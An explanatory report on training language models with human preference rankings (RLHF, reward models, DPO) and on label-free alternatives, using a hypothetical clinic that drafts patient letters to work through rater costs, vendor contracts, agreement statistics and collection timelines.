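# Fine-tuning language models without human preference rankings: cost, time and availability

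## What human rankings do in training a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of several answers is better. It is one part of post-training, which turns a model that can predict text into a useful and well-behaved assistant. People have to read and rank the answers, and in a specialised field they usually have to be specialists.

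Suppose a clinic wants a model to draft letters to patients about test results, medication changes and preparation for procedures. It has a model it can adapt and several years of its doctors' letters. Whether it should also pay the doctors to rank the model's drafts depends on what the rankings would add to what the model can learn from those letters.

### From base model to ranked drafts

Training starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, so it continues a prompt and has no particular tendency to answer it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties.

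Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The team collects demonstrations, each a prompt with one good answer, and trains the model to reproduce the answers. The clinic could use its old letters, pairing each with the notes the doctor worked from. After SFT, the model's drafts should look like the clinic's letters.

Next, the model writes several drafts for the same patient, and a rater, here a doctor, orders them from better to worse. Each ordering is split into preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa but noted that this might have changed. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

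The team trains a second model, the reward model, on these pairs to score any answer. In the last step, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model replaces the human raters in this step, a limited number of rankings can guide a much larger amount of training.

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard historical case, described by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, screened partly on how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. The supervised fine-tuning stage used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. For the reward model, the contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000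 customer prompts and no human labels.

The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, rather than comparing two at a time, because one ranking of K answers orders every pair among them. That gives K(K−1)/2 pairs per prompt, or 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. Over 33,000 prompts, the total is between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

Those 36 pairs give less information than 36 separate judgements would, though, because they all come from one reading of one set of answers. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass, meaning it fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones. They solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step.

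Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, but that figure combines the effects of the demonstrations and the rankings. The comparison with the model that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations is more relevant to the clinic, and InstructGPT beat that model about 73% of the time. This is a big gain, but it was measured on general customer requests with a 2022 model. It is a reason to take rankings seriously for patient letters, not an estimate of how much they would help.

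The rankings also reflected the raters' tastes and the instructions they were given. Ouyang and colleagues describe their raters as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater because of cost. While producing training data, raters had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers reversed this order for the final evaluation. A clinic that copied the training instructions would wrongly teach its model to put helpfulness first.

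The drafts the doctors rank should also come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, explains that teams want such "on-policy" data. In reinforcement learning the term strictly means data from the latest version of the model, but people use it more loosely for preference data. Models write differently, so rankings of one model's drafts are a less reliable guide to another's. Lambert concedes that there is little public documentation of this, but he points to research that found on-policy data particularly important for RLHF.

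If the clinic switches to a different base model next year, its doctors' rankings of the old model's drafts will therefore lose some of their value. The switch doesn't affect the value of the old letters, because SFT only needs good answers to imitate, whoever or whatever wrote them.

### Turning rankings into scores

A ranking is an order and a reward is a number. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

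P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If two drafts have equal scores, the chance that A is preferred is 50%. If A leads by 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. (InstructGPT's raters also agreed 73% of the time, but that is a coincidence.) A lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores so that it assigns high probability to the raters' choices. For each pair, training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the reward model scores the chosen draft 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the rejected draft 1 higher, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the chosen draft's score relative to the rejected draft's.

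The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every draft for a patient changes nothing. A high score therefore means only that a letter is better than some other letter, not that it is good. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen answer in the data may simply be the least bad. If all four drafts give the wrong dose, the doctor's ranking still yields six pairs, but the reward model can learn from them only which wrong letter reads best.

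The single number also combines many influences on a rater's choice. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on the subject lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the rater's culture and even the interface. One doctor may prefer a draft because it has the right follow-up date and another because it is kind, but the records of their choices are identical. People's preferences also shift with context and are sometimes circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no set of scores can represent. RLHF works in practice despite this, but the reward model is a rough summary of the raters' preferences, and the training depends heavily on it.

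The reinforcement learning step penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model. It maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, which grows as they assign more different probabilities to the same answers. Without this penalty, the model can drift towards odd text that happens to score well but is unlike the ranked answers used to train the reward model.

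### Direct preference optimization

Running two models and a reinforcement learning loop is complicated and often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of this. The best solution to the objective just described multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability for the answer and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from another for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels.

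What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO). For one preference pair, with π for the probability that the model in training gives an answer and ref for the probability that the reference model gives it:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(chosen) / ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / ref(rejected)) ).

The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one than it was at the start. Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen letter 20 times as probable as before and the rejected letter a twentieth as probable, the bracket comes to about 0.6 and the loss falls to 0.44. Because the loss depends only on how the two ratios compare, it can also fall while the chosen letter becomes less probable, as long as the rejected letter's probability falls by a larger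 factor.

The formula gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. DPO did as well as the older method or better in their tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters.

With DPO, the clinic would not need a reward model or a reinforcement learning loop, but the doctors would have just as much work because DPO needs the same preference pairs.

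### Why anyone ranks at all

The usual argument for using human rankings is that judging is easier than writing. Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions behind preference data, and Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For example, a doctor can tell which of two letters will frighten a patient without having to write a better one.

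The other reason is that nobody knows how to write the goal down as a formula. A program can check whether a letter names the right drug, but not whether it is "reassuring without being misleading". There is also no single correct letter, which is a difficulty for SFT because, as Liu and colleagues point out, tone, politeness and harmlessness are hard to convey through one ideal response. Unlike a demonstration, a preference pair also shows the model something to avoid.

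The first argument is weaker for the clinic because its doctors write these letters anyway. The clinic already has demonstrations on file, whereas every ranking would be new work. The argument about tone still applies.

### What "label-free" can mean

The DPO loss does not depend on who or what made the choice. A doctor, another model or a rule could pick the better of two letters. Training without pairs is also possible. Researchers describe many of these options as "label-free", so a reader has to check which label each one does without.

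One option is to stop after SFT and train on demonstrations only. OpenAI did this with earlier versions of InstructGPT, which it offered to customers before the ranked version existed. This requires no rankings but may still take a lot of human work. OpenAI's contractors wrote the demonstrations, and writing a demonstration usually takes more labour than ranking an item. The clinic's archive also took human labour, but it looks free because the clinic has already paid the salaries.

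Another option is to keep the preference pairs but have a machine or a rule choose the preferred answer. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (2024) distinguishes alignment with human preference labels from alignment with labels generated by language models, commonly called AI feedback. *ZEBRA* (2025) uses a cruder rule, preferring the answer from whichever model has the better benchmark scores, so neither a person nor a machine has to compare the two texts. Lambert describes a neater rule for instructions that a program can check, which is to prompt a model once with the constraint and once without, then prefer the answer that obeys it. The clinic could build pairs this way for "use no abbreviations", but not for "be kind", which a program can't check.

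Taken most literally, training without human rankings means using no outside labels of any kind. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) describes two such methods. In one, the model answers the same question many times, the most common answer is provisionally treated as correct, and each attempt earns 1 if it matches and 0 if not. The other rewards the model for its own confidence. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that such rewards bring early gains and then a collapse, and that they amplify the model's existing tendencies. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, so it suits arithmetic but not letter-writing. The clinic could instead train the model further on raw medical text, but Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025), in *IKnow*, warn that doing this naively to a model that already follows instructions makes it worse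 at following them.

Papers use "label-free" in different ways. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, use it for a method in which a separate model scores every answer by how predictable the text is to that model. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) and *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) both contrast "label-free" methods with ones that have the correct answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, using agreement among several other models as a reward raised a model's score on a mathematics test by 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 for training on the answer key. That is a good result for replacing an answer key, but it gives the clinic almost no information about replacing a doctor's opinion of a letter, because the missing labels were correct answers rather than opinions.

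Even fine-tuning that uses no human rankings still involves people. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) arrange methods in levels, from people judging each answer, through reusable evaluators, to rewards that need no human evaluation. They note that human-made objectives, data and tools can remain at every level. Even if the clinic never ranks a draft, for example, someone there still decides which old letters are good enough to imitate.

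## What human rankings cost

If the clinic does ask its doctors to rank drafts, the bill starts as a multiplication:

cost = prompts × raters per prompt × hours per judgement × hourly rate.

A real project's cost also includes checking the raters' work, any rankings the team discards, and the vendor's margin if an outside firm supplies the raters.

### The clinic's budget

If the clinic picks 5,000 prompts, each a set of patient notes with two drafts of the letter, three doctors would judge each pair of drafts. A doctor needs about ten minutes to read the notes and both drafts and decide. That comes to 150,000 minutes, or 2,500 hours. At $150 an hour, the clinic would pay $375,000.

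It could instead hire general raters, who might take three minutes per pair at $20 an hour, or have a language model judge each pair once.

| Who judges | Judgements | Time each | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three doctors per prompt | 15,000 | 10 minutes | $150 an hour | $375,000 |
| Three general raters per prompt | 15,000 | 3 minutes | $20 an hour | $15,000 |
| A language model | 5,000 | – | $0.01 a pair | $50 |

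These inputs are illustrative, and the three totals pay for different kinds of judgment. A general rater can tell which letter is clearer or kinder but would probably miss a wrong dose, which is one reason three minutes might be enough.

A doctor's judgement costs $25 and a general rater's costs $1, because doctors are paid 7.5 times as much per hour and spend 3.3 times as long reading. The clinic can do little about doctors' pay, but it may be able to shorten the reading. If a one-page summary of the notes cut each judgement to six minutes, the clinic would save $150,000, though the doctors might then miss errors that only the full notes reveal.

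Ranking more drafts at once also lowers the price per pair. Suppose four of the ten minutes go on the notes and three on each draft. Four drafts would then take 16 minutes and cost $40, or $6.67 for each of the six pairs instead of $25. Pairs from one reading carry less information than separate judgements, so a clinic comparing quotes should ask how many prompts and readings it is buying, as well as how many pairs.

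The extra costs can be large. Vendors seldom publish their margins, although *Futures of the data foundry business model*, in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes them as small. Discarded work may add more to the cost. Lambert writes in his textbook that a team with a smaller contract, such as one of about $500,000, should expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. He adds that vendors often discount the first batches to win the customer, so the price of a pilot may be lower than the price of the full order.

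Suppose the vendor adds 20%, checks add another 10%, and the clinic discards a fifth of the rankings it buys. It then has to order 25% more to end up with the same number of usable rankings. Compounded, these increases raise the cost from $375,000 to about $619,000. Using its own doctors would avoid the vendor's margin, but they would have less time for patients.

Buying human preference data may also achieve little. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that when his team at Hugging Face, an AI company, first bought such data, the team wasn't well enough prepared to get meaningful improvements from it.

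### What raters earn

The assumed $150 an hour for doctors is within the wide range of rates currently advertised. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertised pay from the job boards of platforms that recruit people to train AI. On 4 December 2026, it compared 15 platforms for medicine and nursing. The median advertised rate was $37 an hour on the lowest-paying platform and $180 on the highest. The clinic's 2,500 hours would cost $92,500 at the lower rate and $450,000 at the higher. The category includes nurses, so the lower rate may be a poor guide to what doctors charge.

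Salaries provide another check. The average radiologist in the United States earned $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That is about $275 an hour for 52 weeks of 40 hours. Radiologists are among the better-paid doctors, but if the letters were about scans and the clinic had to match that rate, it would pay nearly $690,000 before any extras.

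The range is even wider for lawyers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that recruiters were offering a civil rights attorney up to $400 an hour in October 2026. The same article gave $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. For legal work, the medians on the 11 platforms that AITraining.jobs compared ranged from $20 to $141. A law firm with the clinic's workload would pay $1 million at the $400 rate and $50,000 at the lowest median.

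The choice of platform therefore has a large effect on cost. For roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs found that the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In the combined law, medicine and finance category, the ratio was 12.5, with a median of $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Some of this difference must come from grouping different jobs under one label, so the cheapest platform isn't necessarily good value.

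The $20 an hour for general raters looks low. An undated posting, Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, offers $50 to $60 an hour to people with some postgraduate study or a few years' experience, but that job involves writing research questions and evaluation materials, which is harder than choosing between two letters. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on 5 December 2026, though that figure includes experts' rates. At $55 an hour, the clinic's general raters would cost $41,250 instead of $15,000. Rates near $20 do exist. The lowest platform median on the rate card for work in English was $12.

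Advertised rates show what the worker would earn, which is less than a buyer pays through a vendor. They also don't show how much work anyone gets at that rate. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) reports that pay at Mercor averaged $110 an hour in October, but warns that listings don't show how common specialist assignments are or how steadily contractors can find paid hours.

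### Published prices per comparison

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024), gives the best-documented price for a single comparison. It uses list prices from 2023 to calculate the cost of reading a Reddit post and two summaries of it and choosing the better summary.

One estimate of the cost of a human judgement uses the rates of Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged $90 to $129 for 1,000 units of 50 words, or about $0.11 per unit at the midpoint. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so one judgement cost about $0.67 (304 ÷ 50 × $0.11).

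For a model, they used GPT-4's price of $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The model read 830 tokens of instructions and text and wrote 61 tokens of reasoning, costing just under $0.03. Models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers ran every comparison twice, swapping the summaries the second time. That brought the price to about $0.06, roughly an eleventh of the human price.

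Lee and colleagues say that the estimate leaves out the cost of training the raters, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the model. It is also based on price lists, not on what they spent. It uses the price of GPT-4, but their experiments used Google's PaLM 2 for the labelling.

The human figure also depends on raters working quickly. If a rater spent three minutes on each comparison, $0.67 would amount to $13.40 an hour, including Google's share. Charging by the word also makes long documents expensive. If the clinic's notes and two letters ran to 1,500 words, each judgement would cost $3.30 at the same rate, and all 15,000 would cost $49,500. This also suggests that $15,000 is too low for general raters.

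By 2026 the gap was much larger. According to Lambert, one piece of human preference data costs $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while one from a model costs less than $0.01. The human data therefore costs at least 100 times as much, and sometimes more than 1,000 times. His example of a model is GPT-4o, which was already old by then.

Most of the change comes from the models. According to Lambert, the cost of human labour stays roughly constant, while models get better at judging and a given level of performance gets cheaper. Based on Lee and colleagues' token counts, the cost of a model judgement falls below one cent once tokens cost about a sixth of GPT-4's 2023 price.

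The price of human rankings may also have risen because the work has become harder. As models improve, people's judgements are worth buying mainly on harder tasks, and Interconnects argues that this lets vendors charge more. The two sets of prices are for different tasks, so they can't show how much of the increase comes from harder work and how much from higher prices for the same work.

The clinic's guess of $0.01 a pair is reasonable, but the actual cost could be higher because patient notes are longer than Reddit posts and a judge that reasons at length writes far more than 61 tokens. This hardly affects the decision, because the model would cost $300 at $0.06 a pair and $5,000 even at $1 a pair.

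Checking the model's judgements would cost more than the judgements themselves. To see whether the model agreed with doctors, three doctors could each judge 200 of the same pairs, which would take 100 hours and cost the clinic $15,000. A realistic budget for a model judge in medicine is therefore thousands of dollars, nearly all of it for people's time.

### What disagreement adds

The clinic's budget covers three doctors for each prompt, which triples the bill. Using three helps because raters disagree, and a majority is more reliable than one person.

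If each doctor independently picks the better letter 73% of the time, all three will be right 38.9% of the time (0.73³) and exactly two will be right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.73² × 0.27), so the majority will be right about 82% of the time. The clinic would pay $375,000 instead of $125,000 for an improvement of nine percentage points. With five doctors, the majority would be right 87% of the time, but the clinic would pay another $250,000, or $625,000 in total, for only about five more points.

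The clinic can get the same 82% accuracy for less money by asking two doctors first and calling in a third only when they disagree. If the first two agree, a third vote couldn't change the majority. Under the same assumptions, two doctors disagree 39% of the time, so each prompt needs 2.39 judgements on average, and the total cost falls to about $299,000.

The 73% is an assumed accuracy, which is different from the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is independently right with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 73% therefore implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of three about 93% of the time. A team that treats its agreement rate as an accuracy rate will underestimate its raters' accuracy.

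Agreement in other projects is also far from complete. When Lee and colleagues had people evaluate their finished models, three raters independently ranked the answers in each of about 2,000 items. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). They got values between 0.6 and 0.7, which they call reasonable. With three raters, that corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.4 to 0.55 between pairs of raters.

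The raters' disagreement carries over into the reward model. In 2023, Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* put reward models' accuracy at 65–75% on held-out data and attributed the errors to noise in human preferences. Lee and colleagues' reward models matched people's choices 79% of the time on summaries, 76% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness. These figures partly reflect the models' limits, so they don't measure rater agreement directly.

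Extra raters help only with some kinds of error. Lambert describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias. A majority vote can remove noise, because one doctor's lapse of attention is unlikely to coincide with another's. But three doctors at the same clinic may all prefer longer letters, or all overlook the same ambiguous phrase, in which case their majority vote is no better than one doctor's. The calculation also assumes that one letter is better. If one doctor values bluntness and another values warmth, a third vote decides which letter goes into the data but doesn't make that letter better.

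The clinic could also spend the $375,000 on having one doctor judge each of 15,000 prompts. At 73% accuracy, that gives 10,950 correct choices and 4,050 wrong ones, whereas three doctors judging each of 5,000 prompts give about 4,100 correct choices and 900 wrong ones. A reward model can still learn from data with some wrong choices because it picks up patterns across many prompts, so the larger, noisier set may well train a better one. Several raters are easier to justify for the few hundred prompts that the clinic sets aside for testing, where a wrong label directly distorts the result.

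### Llama 2's data bill

Few developers say what they paid for rankings. The best-known figure is Lambert's estimate for Llama 2, the family of models Meta released in 2023. Meta reported buying more than a million comparisons, at a time when similar open datasets barely reached 100,000.

He first put it at about $20 million. Days later, in Interconnects, he corrected that to about $8 million. He had overlooked the difference between prompts and turns, which are the separate exchanges within a conversation. Each prompt had four turns. Dividing $20 million by four gives $5 million, so the new figure must include another adjustment, which he doesn't explain. In a later Interconnects post, *Alignment-as-a-service*, he gives a range of $6–10 million, based on the price per comparison in known public contracts.

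As the correction shows, totals calculated from the same price list can differ by a factor of four, depending on whether the vendor charges for a whole conversation or for each answer within it. Lambert couldn't tell which unit a list of Scale AI's prices used. The clinic's letters avoid this problem because each has one prompt and one answer.

Meta paid about $8 million for a million comparisons, or about $8 each, which is within the range that Lambert later gave for 2026. The clinic's doctors would cost three times as much per judgement, but its whole order would cost less than a twentieth of what Meta paid.

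Meta's total spending on human data was higher than $8 million. According to Interconnects, that sum paid for one of many experiments that a company like Meta would run, and other models needed their own data. Lambert thinks buyers likely spend millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a final model. Dividing a released model's data bill by its number of comparisons therefore understates what the developer spent learning to use them.

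### Labelling compared with computing

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that labelling for leading models in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the marginal compute.

The labelling total is the sum of estimated revenues of the main data companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. The computing total is the sum of the reported costs of training six models released in 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. Dividing the labelling total by the computing total gives the ratio of 3.1.

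The two totals don't cover the same activity. The first includes everything the labelling firms sold, to any customer. Scale AI made its name labelling data for self-driving cars and the military, and it still has a defence business. Even the language-model work includes demonstrations and evaluations as well as rankings. The first total also omits the wages of raters whom some developers employ directly. This omission is probably smaller than the overcount, but Zhu and Kang's figures aren't enough to confirm that.

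The computing total covers only the final training run of each model, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge, and leaves out earlier research and the cost of building data centres. But the labelling revenue includes data that customers bought for experiments and then discarded. A fairer comparison would include the computing used for experiments. If that cost more than 2.1 times as much as the final runs, the total for computing would be higher than for labelling.

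Their growth figures need even more caution. They report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute most of the 88-fold growth to Mercor, whose annual recurring revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million. The whole market can't have grown that fast. Scale AI alone took in about $870 million in 2024, and Interconnects cites a Forbes report that Scale's revenue was already running at $750 million a year in late 2023. If total labelling revenue had grown 88-fold, Scale's 2023 sales would have been far larger than the entire market's.

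Zhu and Kang also give two case studies, both assuming a price of $100 per label. Training MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, took about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 examples. Labeling the examples would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. Training SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, took $360 of computing and 600 examples. Labeling those would cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing.

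They argue that the conclusion would hold even if their price per label were ten times too high, since labelling would still cost about 3 times as much as computing for MiniMax-M1 and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL. That is correct, but the reduced price of $10 is still at the expensive end of the published prices for a comparison. Labelling and computing cost the same at $3.57 a label for MiniMax-M1 and $0.60 for SkyRL-SQL. Below those prices, computing costs more.

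More importantly, MiniMax didn't report paying people for these labels. Zhu and Kang calculated what the examples would have cost if people had labelled them, and they note that a developer can get data from another model instead. The examples are also problems with checkable answers, so we can't learn much about the price of rankings from either case.

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, studied 64 models and estimated that paying people to write their training text from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. That text consists of books, papers, code and web pages, most of which developers got without paying the writers. The estimate supports an argument about what developers owe those writers, and it doesn't measure what developers spend on raters.

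Lambert takes nearly the opposite view from Zhu and Kang. He writes in Interconnects that human data could still look like a "cheap bottom-line item" next to the cost of chips, and he expects companies to buy more chips instead of data wherever they can choose. He gives no ratio, and he compares labelling with a developer's much larger overall spending on chips, so both views could be right.

His own figures for Llama 2 fall between the two positions. In Interconnects, he put the project's total cost at $20–45 million, including $8 million for preference data. Preference data was therefore 18–40% of the total, a substantial share but well short of three times the computing bill. This is one rough estimate for a model from 2023.

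The large developers' budgets are a poor guide for the clinic, which would start from a model that someone else has already paid to train. Its own computing bill would therefore be small, as it was for SkyRL-SQL. If fine-tuning took $5,000 of computing, the doctors' rankings would cost 75 times as much.

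## How long collection takes and who can do it

Even with $375,000 to spend, the clinic would have to find raters, teach them the task and wait while they read, so it couldn't have its rankings by next week. The delay matters because the team may have replaced the model before the raters finish judging its drafts. For some fields, languages and kinds of record, the clinic might not find suitable raters at all.

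### Buying from a vendor

Lambert describes a purchase step by step, using the example of a contract of about $500,000 with deliveries over six weeks. He considers this a small contract and says that much larger ones can run very differently.

The buyer finds a vendor and signs a contract. The default terms often prohibit the buyer from releasing the results openly. The two sides then agree on written instructions, which are usually long and cover many corner cases and priorities. The clinic's instructions, for example, would have to specify whether a kind letter with a vague follow-up date is better than a curt one with the exact date. If they don't, each doctor will decide alone, and the clinic will pay for inconsistent rankings.

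Rankings then arrive in weekly batches. The buyer spends the first weeks working out what it wants and how to ask for it, and discards the most rankings during this time. By week four or five, the data should be visibly improving the model.

The buyer can see that improvement only if it trains on each batch as it comes in, so its training code, tests and plan for using the results have to be ready before the first delivery. Otherwise it can't tell the vendor what to change until most of the contract is over.

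The six weeks don't include finding a vendor, negotiating with it or waiting for raters. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a buyer that starts a month late can't assume the same raters will be free.

According to Lambert, customers have also repeatedly had to threaten vendors with legal or financial action to get the data they had contracted for. Vendors can also close. In November 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the labelling firm Sama was winding down and selling its assets. A customer whose vendor closed halfway through a contract would probably have to calibrate a new set of raters.

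### Why delay costs more for rankings

Rankings should be on-policy, meaning that they compare outputs from the model being trained, so raters can't start until the team has a model close to the final one. Unlike the clinic's old letters, the rankings lose value as the team changes that model.

The team may also have to keep the model running while the raters work. In a conversation with several turns, each new reply depends on which one the rater picked before, so the model has to generate it on the spot. The clinic could generate all 10,000 drafts beforehand because each letter stands alone.

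Lambert's team at Hugging Face was disappointed with its first purchase of human preference rankings, and the timing made matters worse. According to Lambert's account in Interconnects, the rankings compared answers from models the team was training and were delivered over six weeks. The data still hadn't helped by the last weeks, but the team had to keep collecting rankings of answers from models it had little confidence in.

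The team couldn't easily reuse those rankings in a later attempt with different models. The clinic could reduce this risk by having a language model judge all 5,000 pairs, for about $50, and rehearsing its whole training process on the results before any doctor ranked a letter.

The evidence is less clear on how quickly rankings lose their value. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM, a model with 9 billion parameters, by DPO on pairs of its own answers, and repeated the procedure with answers from another model. EuroLLM did better in 10 of 14 settings with its own answers, but gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, with the other model's. *CroCo* attributes the difference to which model wrote the answers. But the other model was a third of EuroLLM's size, so weaker answers may explain part of the difference.

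The usefulness of a preference pair can change even within one training run. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) scored 4,134 pairs by how useful they were to the model at three points in its training. The correlation between the early and late orderings fell below 0.5, so many of the most useful pairs at the start were no longer the most useful at the end. A pair can become less useful because the model has already learned from it, even if its ranking is still correct.

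Some evidence points the other way. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) trained models in two rounds, using their own answers and other models' answers in every order. Other models' answers could work better early on, while the model was still learning the basic preferences, but its own answers worked better later. If that holds for letters, the clinic need not worry much about which model writes the first drafts, but it should save some of its doctors' time for drafts from the nearly finished model.

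Meta deals with ageing data by collecting new data continuously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between January 2024 and September 2025, about one every six weeks. Meta gave each finished version to data vendors and its own specialists, who chatted with it and judged its replies, and used those judgements to train later versions. It had done something similar for Llama 2, in 14 stages. The clinic can't keep its doctors available for repeated rounds of judging.

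### The clinic's calendar

The clinic's plan needs 2,500 hours of doctors' time. If 20 doctors each give five hours a week, they supply 100 hours a week and finish in 25 weeks. If the clinic discards a fifth of the rankings and replaces them, they finish in 31 weeks.

To finish in six weeks, each doctor would have to spend about 21 hours a week on rankings, which is half a normal working week. The money-saving methods in the previous section are more realistic and also save time.

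| Plan for 5,000 prompts | Hours | Weeks with 20 doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Three doctors, 10 minutes each | 2,500 | 25 |
| Two doctors, and a third if they disagree | 1,992 | 20 |
| Three doctors, 6 minutes each with a summary of the notes | 1,500 | 15 |
| One doctor, 10 minutes | 833 | 8 |

The second plan would take somewhat longer in practice, because the third doctor can't start on a pair until the first two have finished it. Only the last plan comes close to Lambert's six weeks, and it has no majority vote.

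In 2026 the leading developers released new models every few months, and sometimes only weeks apart. A better model would probably appear before the clinic's 25 weeks were up. The clinic could ignore it, since its current model would still write letters as well as before. But if it switched in week 13, about half of its rankings would be of the old model's drafts.

Small research teams face the same problem. Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson used Llama 2 in *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* because it was the most powerful open model available when they ran their experiments. Meta had replaced it with Llama 3 by the time they published in March 2025.

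### When a buyer can get rankings in minutes

Simple judgements can come back much faster. In 2019 OpenAI hired Scale AI to supply raters for training GPT-2 on human preferences. According to Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019), OpenAI needed about 5,000 judgements an hour, each returned within 30 minutes. At that rate, the clinic's 15,000 judgements would take about three hours.

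But the work was much easier to distribute among many people. In one task, a rater read a short passage of fiction and chose the happiest of four continuations, each about a sentence long. Thousands of people could do that with little training. If each judgement instead took a doctor ten minutes, about 830 doctors would need to work at the same time to produce 5,000 an hour.

Scale also had to give up some of its usual checks. It normally sent each item to several people and held back each batch until it knew more about the raters' accuracy. OpenAI's deadline left no time for either, so Scale had one person answer each item and returned the answer without holding it back. Instead, it mixed in test items on which trusted raters had nearly all agreed, and removed raters who did badly on them.

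The tests worked until the raters had to pick the most descriptive continuation. The right answer was usually the longest, so raters could pass by choosing the longest option, and they earned more that way than by reading. Scale noticed that quality and the average time per task were both falling, and added test items on which the longest option was wrong.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI collected many of the rankings while the language model was still training. The model wrote answers, raters judged them, and the team retrained the reward model at intervals. A bug in any part could break the run. The team often discovered a fall in quality only after training had ended. By the time Scale identified a bad rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices.

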